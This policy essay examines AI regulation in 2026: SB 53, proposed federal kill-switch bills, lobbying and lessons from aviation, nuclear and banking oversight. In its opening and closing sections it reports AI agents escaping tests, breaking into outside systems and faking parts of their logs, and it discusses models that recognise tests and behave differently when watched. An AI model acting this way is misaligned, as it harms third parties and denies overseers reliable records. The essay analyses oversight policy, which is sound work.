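Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also escaped from tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta also reported an incident. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May attack in which agents took over a German website, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, which became public about four months later through journalists rather than a regulator. SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

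If a rule had required developers to report the German attack within 15 days, California officials would have known in early summer that OpenAI's agents could escape. They might not have acted on it, but they would have had a reason to ask about the next test.

In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's systems. OpenAI also said it was tightening the controls on its agents and isolating its tests better.

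SB 53 lets the state punish a large developer that doesn't follow the safety framework it publishes. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, cited this requirement to argue that OpenAI might have broken the law when it released its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the group is right, the fine could be $1 million for each violation.

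The state's own case relies on older law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into the company's security incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

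California's suit is also some evidence against the fear that a government will protect an industry it depends on. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. However, the suit was brought by an elected attorney general, who has different incentives from a finance ministry.

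### Pauses that companies chose

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After another agent got past its restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

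These pauses show that developers will sometimes slow down without being ordered to, even when it costs them money. But each pause followed a failure, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide the safeguards its models needed. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-company game explains the change, since a company that is careful alone loses sales to a hasty rival. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses the leading developers, warned that many of them were quietly abandoning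 safety commitments.

A company may restrain itself because it expects a stricter rule if it doesn't. Researchers call this acting in the shadow of regulation, and the timing of recent events is consistent with it. In a letter on 12 February, the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Anthropic's new policy took effect twelve days after the letter, when federal rules looked very unlikely. By August, California was holding hearings and members of Congress had introduced bills to shut down dangerous models, and the companies paused.

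The companies had also just seen their own agents attack strangers, which could have been reason enough to act. They might also have feared lawsuits or losing customers. The timing alone doesn't show which of these motives led to their decisions.

Regulation may even have discouraged Anthropic from keeping its pledge. Under SB 53, the state can enforce promises in a developer's published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped the pledge less than two months after the law took effect, although the change it made suggests that competition was the main reason.

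### Why one year of evidence settles little

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The law may have prevented worse incidents or made no difference, and it is hard to tell which. All the leading American developers do business in California, so there is no similar group of companies outside the law to compare them with. Chinese developers differ in too many other ways. Comparing 2026 with 2025 doesn't help much either, because the models became far more capable in between. A rise in disclosed incidents could mean that the systems had become more dangerous or that companies had become more open about incidents.

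A more modest test of SB 53 is whether it produces evidence for later policies, which *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes as the law's purpose. Companies decide how to manage risks and disclose what they have done, and public bodies check their claims. But the evidence about the most alarming event of the law's first year came from the victim, the developer and investigators the developer had invited. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

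Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, which is a fair defence of a new law, but they want California to get better information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already copied much of the law. People also move easily between the organisations involved. Of those who worked on the Carnegie study, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI and one has joined the Californian office that receives the reports.

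### Who could stop a model

The federal government has already stopped a developer from offering its models. Anthropic halted access to two of them on 12 June because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export controls limit what foreigners may buy or use. Congress has never passed a law that says when a model is too dangerous for anyone to use, or who should decide. Several bills would do so:

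| Bill | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | It presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | It causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | It poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
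| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | It is unsafe, in a sense still under negotiation |
| Senator Kennedy's bill | The company itself | The company decides |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the powers in the first two. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, so it could apply to a model like the unreleased one that attacked Hugging Face. It would also require independent audits and incident reports.

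Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, but the bill would not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies only to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

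The bill's fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. OpenAI's revenue was about $109 million a day in the third quarter, so the maximum fine for defying an order would have been less than a fifth of that. A government would need another way to stop a company willing to pay.

Anthropic's draft would give the government the narrowest power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A near-term risk would be enough, so the government could act before 50 people had been hurt, but it would have to persuade a judge that the risk was real. Outside evaluators would review each developer and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend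 on their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that hoped for another contract might still be reluctant to report a danger.

Under the draft, no other federal body could suspend a model, so June's suspension would probably have required a judge. That would protect Anthropic from a government that acts on unpublished criteria, but it would also slow down an official who had good reason to act quickly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

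The Senate draft came from two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch but leave it in the company's hands. The switch would help if the company wanted to stop a malfunction, but not if it preferred to keep going.

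None of these powers would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know until days afterwards that its agents were responsible, and officials would not have known to order a shutdown. The bills' requirements for monitoring and audits may therefore matter more than their kill switches. Two other proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers or operators of agents that hack into their systems, without waiting for a regulator to act.

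The other main dispute is whether federal law should override state law. Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft would both override some state rules. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred new state requirements on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow, but if Congress made it too weak, states couldn't make up for it with stricter rules.

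### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has also repeatedly said that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China.

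Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump may still be persuadable. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. If Trump did change his mind, Republican votes would probably be needed too, and Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act could lose her some. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A stricter bill may now pass the House more easily but be easier for Trump to veto.

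Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the new members arrive in January, but Kennedy predicted in September that no AI bill was likely to pass in that period. If the bill fails, Lieu's election on 18 November to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats should help him afterwards.

The new majority can investigate without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies can ignore that request, but from January the committees can issue subpoenas. The committees could then ask OpenAI what it knew in May, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

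Democrats have not yet agreed on who would run such an inquiry. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Chuck Schumer, re-elected as the party's Senate leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee with the House.

States can act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Those attorneys general could bring suits like Bonta's under their states' existing laws.

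## Whether regulation prevented disasters in other industries

California's AI safety law is less than a year old, but governments have regulated workplaces, airlines, nuclear plants and banks for decades. The strongest evidence that inspections make companies safer comes from ordinary workplaces, where accidents happen often enough for researchers to measure whether inspections reduce them.

### Random inspections in California

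Inspectors often visit a workplace because something has gone wrong there, so inspected workplaces tend to look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a fairer comparison possible. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the randomly chosen workplaces with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions.

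The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than companies' own logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better records, which makes injuries appear to rise. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

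The inspections did not appear to destroy jobs. Employment at inspected firms rose 2.7% relative to uninspected firms, with an interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, which makes a large loss unlikely. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of uninspected firms. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

Levine described random selection as the gold standard for this kind of research, but the Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't know which firms Cal/OSHA had chosen from, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports the result. It found that each randomly allocated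 federal inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined many studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, but few of those studies chose workplaces at random.

If the 2.4 injuries prevented by inspections were 9% of the total, a workplace in the federal study would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. Researchers can detect a 9% fall when there are thousands of injuries. But if 409 companies each had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, they would cause about two disasters in five years on average. Inspections that reduced the risk by 9% would lower that to 1.9, a difference too small to detect.

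Employers also pay for many of the injuries they cause. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, so the inspectors were partly showing companies how to save money. An AI developer would gain much less from similar advice, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

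When an airliner crashes, international rules require an investigation to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board examine the wreckage and flight recorders. The board does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the agency that does, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the investigators find a faulty part, the FAA can order every American airline to replace it.

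Regulators also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a system for pilots to report confidentially to NASA. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. California's AI law, by contrast, did not require OpenAI to report even an attack on another company.

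Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and simulators account for some of this improvement. But compulsory investigations helped spread the lessons of each crash to other airlines.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts on its behalf. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on readings from a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but important FAA officials didn't know about the change. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training,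 which gave it a reason to present the aircraft as little different from earlier 737s.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

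The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. The FAA also no longer knew enough about this aircraft to notice what Boeing had left out. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would have the same problem.

### Nuclear power

Reactor manufacturers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the combinations of failures that could cause one and multiplying the probabilities. For its AP1000 reactor, Westinghouse estimated one core-damaging accident in about 2 million years of operation. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compared such estimates with the operating record of commercial reactors. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) used a narrower definition of a core melt, while Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about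 the safety of nuclear reactors?* used a broader one.

| | Accidents | Reactor-years | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, counting each damaged reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

Even the lowest of these rates is hundreds of times higher than Westinghouse's estimate. The AP1000 is newer than most of the reactors in the record, but Raju finds that even large improvements in safety over time could hardly explain the gap. One reason for the gap is that failures can share a cause. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. A developer that relied on several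 copies of one AI model to check each other's work could make the same mistake of assuming that failures are independent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every American nuclear plant and can order a plant to shut down. It did so in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. There is some evidence that this kind of oversight reduces minor accidents. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that a reactor whose licence review took 1% longer had 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents once it was running. The average review took 21 months before a 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews, and 46 months for applications pending at the time of the ruling. If the pattern held over such a large increase, it would mean roughly a quarter fewer incidents. Benson warns that his data can't show that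 the longer reviews caused the improvement.

A regulator's power to shut down a plant can also make safety profitable. Around 2000, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies selling electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that their safety improved. The new owners lost a lot of money whenever a reactor was idle, so they had a strong reason to avoid accidents. But Hausman thinks this works only with a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, and she notes that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly.

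Nuclear operators also monitor one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says that INPO has no legal authority over utilities and is meant to supplement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that experts from INPO and other power companies review each American reactor about every two years, and that chief executives hear the criticism in person. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, operators supported INPO because they recognised that one company's actions affect them all.

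Frontier developers have a similar motive, since a catastrophe at one would probably bring restrictions on the others. But James Ellis, who ran INPO, said its work was easier because utilities competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. None of these conditions holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Fewer small accidents do not guarantee fewer large ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) studied 174 nuclear accidents. Among those that cost more than $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became more likely relative to ordinary ones. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage since 1946. Better control may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional huge ones. Another possible explanation is that companies started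 to report more of the small ones. A follow-up paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

### When caution favours coal

Strict rules can cause deaths if they keep people using something more dangerous. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council estimate that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more early deaths a year through air pollution. Wildavsky and Nichols argue in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that adding more and more safety measures often doesn't make the regulated plants safer.

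Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give the largest estimate of the harm in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary study of the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they calculate that the world had 389 fewer plants as a result and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to dirtier air. Qian (2023) reports in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* that older, less safe reactors also stayed in use longer.

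These figures depend on the assumption that construction would have continued on its earlier trend. American companies were already abandoning unfinished reactors in the early 1980s because of high interest rates, weak demand and cost overruns. The study also attributes part of the slowdown to lobbying by fossil fuel companies, so safety rules do not account for all of the 318 million years. The estimate could even support stricter rules, because an accident at one badly run Soviet plant set back nuclear power in many other countries.

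The harm from blocking or delaying an AI model depends on what people would use instead. Blocking a model that would have found a new antibiotic could lead to deaths, but people who have to wait for a better office assistant can keep using the old one.

### How banks met the capital rules

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The international rules agreed in Basel in 1988 required

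capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

Safer assets had lower weights. A business loan counted in full and a typical home mortgage counted at half its value, so a bank with $100 billion of mortgages needed $4 billion of capital. In the early 2000s American regulators gave top-rated securities backed by mortgages a weight of one fifth. If the bank swapped its mortgages for $100 billion of these securities, it needed $1.6 billion, although its money still depended on people repaying their home loans. The companies that issued the securities paid private agencies to rate them.

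Banks also set up separate companies to hold such securities and promised to support them if their lenders withdrew. The rules required little or no capital for promises of less than a year, so banks made 364-day promises and renewed them. When lenders withdrew in 2007, much of the risk returned to the banks.

Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott pointed out in 2009 that Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers, Wachovia and Merrill Lynch had all looked well capitalised, with capital ratios between 12.3% and 16.1% in their last reports before they failed or had to be taken over. The capital rules had not made these banks safe, because the rules measured risk badly and gave banks a reason to hold assets whose risk the formula underestimated.

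After the crisis, regulators added a limit on total borrowing that mostly ignores the Basel weights. In the United States, the Federal Reserve also began to estimate for itself how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. AI laws that apply above a certain number of training calculations could fail as the Basel weights did, because a developer could stay below the threshold and gain capability in other ways, such as letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

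### What a clean record can show

If the risk of a disaster is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n years without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has died. Thirty years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10%, and it would take about 3,000 such years to show that the risk was below 0.1%.

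About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 3/n approximation is too rough for such a short period, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% on the yearly risk. The actual risk could be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn against using the upper limit as an estimate in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and recommend combining the record with whatever else is known. Suppose experts think a technology's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance that the 5% figure is right falls to 18%, and their average estimate of the yearly risk falls to about 1%.

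A record without disasters is also weak evidence that a rule worked. If a rule halved the yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of 30 years without one would rise only from 55% to 74%. Airlines can find out sooner whether a rule works because they make tens of millions of flights a year. Pooling the records of frontier AI developers would help much less, because there are few of them and each new model may carry a different risk from the last.

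### Whether AI regulators could do the same

Regulation has worked best where failures were visible and frequent enough to learn from, and where inspectors had their own knowledge of the industry and could stop dangerous operations. Airlines can't hide a crash, and injured workers can claim compensation regardless of what their employer records. AI failures are easier to miss. OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could record an agent's actions in more detail than any flight recorder captures, but OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, which pilots can't do with a flight recorder.

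Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so lessons from one crash protect later flights. AI developers often replace their models within months, but they still get plenty of feedback about common failures, such as bad medical advice or leaked personal data, because millions of people use the same model. Inspections could probably reduce those failures much as they reduced workplace injuries. The nuclear record gives less reason to expect catastrophic risk to fall at the same rate.

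Independent knowledge is the condition that money could improve most. An AI regulator could place permanent inspectors inside each developer, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, and pay them enough that they wouldn't need to seek a job with the developer. The inspectors would need access to unreleased models and the right to choose their own questions, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have.

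Even if Congress gave an agency clear power to stop dangerous models, the agency might use it too late. Regulators can prevent an aircraft from crashing by grounding it, but ordering a developer to stop a model would not retrieve copies that thieves had already made. Officials may also hesitate if too many people depend on the company. In 2008 governments rescued large banks because letting them close would have spread the losses, and a government might be just as reluctant to shut down a model that hospitals relied on.

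The hardest difference to overcome between aircraft and AI is that an AI system might change its behaviour when it is being tested. Boeing's employees could mislead the FAA, but a wing bends by the same amount whether or not an inspector is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, because the company's engineers programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and to limit pollution fully only while it lasted. An AI system might learn to do something similar without any engineer intending it.

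If a model passed 3,000 safety tests without a dangerous response, the 3/n rule would put the risk below 0.1% per use. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that could recognise the tests might pass all 3,000 and then act dangerously the first time a customer used it. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. Regulators could similarly disguise their tests as ordinary work or monitor models after release, but the first failure they detected through monitoring might be catastrophic.

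## Companies and officials strong enough to change or ignore the rules

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, U.S. airlines stopped flying it. Neither Boeing nor any airline was strong enough to defy the order. A coalition of AI companies and officials might one day be strong enough to get a rule rewritten so that it no longer restricts them, or to ignore the rule while it is still in force.

Voters can reverse a bad rule change at the next election. Open defiance of the rules is much rarer, but if it succeeds, the people responsible may not allow another fair election.

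### How companies influence the people who write rules

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without bribery. Officials may hear from the companies far more often than from anyone else and come to see problems as the companies do.

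According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is most likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the large technology companies have hired much of the talent, own most of the computing and dominate the main research conferences. A regulator looking for an independent expert may therefore find that the best candidates used to work for a developer or need its computers for their research.

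The prospect of an industry job can influence officials without any explicit bargain. An inspector who earns $150,000 and hopes to be earning $1 million at a developer in two years has a reason not to antagonize that developer. The Sanders bill would make its commissioners wait five years before taking such a job. But imposing such a long wait on every inspector would deter some of the people who understand AI best.

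Companies can also help draft the rules. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. Business comments may have contained better evidence, so this doesn't prove that the agencies were wrong to listen.

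Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that AI would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The interviews show how these experts think influence works, but they can't show how often it has changed a law.

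Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who could press a central regulator to protect them. A regulator captured by doctors might ban a safe diagnostic tool while giving little attention to a model that could help someone make a virus.

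### What the money achieved in 2026

The AI industry's two main political networks have reported midterm spending totals higher than the $79 million that campaigners say the industry spent. The $79 million figure is also a misleading measure of opposition to regulation, because the networks were on opposite sides. The table below gives the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

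| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Together the networks spent about $117 million, more than half of it in support of stricter rules. In August the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported an estimate by The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, that the industry had also put more than $20 million into state races, most of it from Meta and Google.

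Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent $8 million opposing him, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him.

The general election went badly for supporters of light regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that a group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a Republican state, but Graham lost. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

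In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. In 2026 it spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he won. Campaign money may matter most when voters care little about the subject, and by November 2026 many cared about AI.

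That may be why the industry's advertisements rarely mentioned it. A New York Times review of 95 advertisements from major AI groups found that seven mentioned AI and none mentioned data centres, according to the campaigners' memo reported by Common Dreams. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an advertisement that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Voters could not have known from it that AI policy was at stake, but the congresswoman could easily find out who had paid for it.

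Blocking a law also takes much less support than passing one, because 41 senators or the president can usually stop a bill. Companies that like the present rules can therefore keep them even if most of the candidates they back lose. These companies also give directly to politicians they may need later. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a tracker of federal filings, lists about $109,000 from AI companies and executives to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,000 to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

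### When company support helps

A company can support a law without having captured it. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them, hoping to sell the substitutes. Its support made a valuable treaty easier to pass. Anthropic's money may likewise help pass rules on dangerous models that Congress would otherwise reject.

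A company tends to prefer rules that burden its rivals more than itself. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it was already publishing a safety framework like the one the law requires. The law could still make people safer if other developers had been less careful. It would be stronger evidence of public spirit if Anthropic backed a rule requiring something burdensome that it was not already doing, such as letting a regulator choose the questions in an investigation.

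### When a rule binds

A company that fails to change a rule can obey it, cheat quietly or defy it openly. A cheat hopes the regulator won't notice. A defier expects to win even if the regulator does. If p is the chance that defiance succeeds, W is the value of success to the defier and L is the value of failure, the rule binds only if obeying is worth at least

pW + (1 − p)L.

Suppose a company values successful defiance of the rules at 100, failed defiance at 0 and obedience at 60. Defiance then has a higher expected value than obedience only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a tax halves the value of obedience to 30, that threshold falls to 30%. A company with a 40% chance of success would obey without the tax but defy the rules with it.

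Harsher punishment raises the threshold. The table also gives the results if failure is worth −100, perhaps because the company's leaders would lose their freedom as well as their money.

| Value of obedience | Threshold if failure is worth 0 | Threshold if failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 80% |
| 30 | 30% | 65% |

None of this matters for an ordinary business. If a bakery had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the government, and failure were worth 0 to it, defiance would be worth 0.0001. The government could take nearly all the bakery's profit and it still wouldn't rebel, though it might cheat or close.

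Frontier developers are in much the same position today. Anthropic is a very valuable company, but it has no army. If it defied a court, its bank could freeze its accounts, its electricity supplier could cut it off and its employees could leave. For now, a developer has far more to gain from influencing a rule than from defying it.

If developers became strong enough to fight the government, a heavy tax could make rebellion more or less likely. It would make obedience less attractive, but it would also leave the company less to spend on gaining power, and the government could spend the revenue on enforcement. In the example, if the tax also cut the company's chance of success from 40% to 20%, defiance would be worth 20 and obedience 30, so the company would obey. A government that waits until a company can resist has to offer it better terms.

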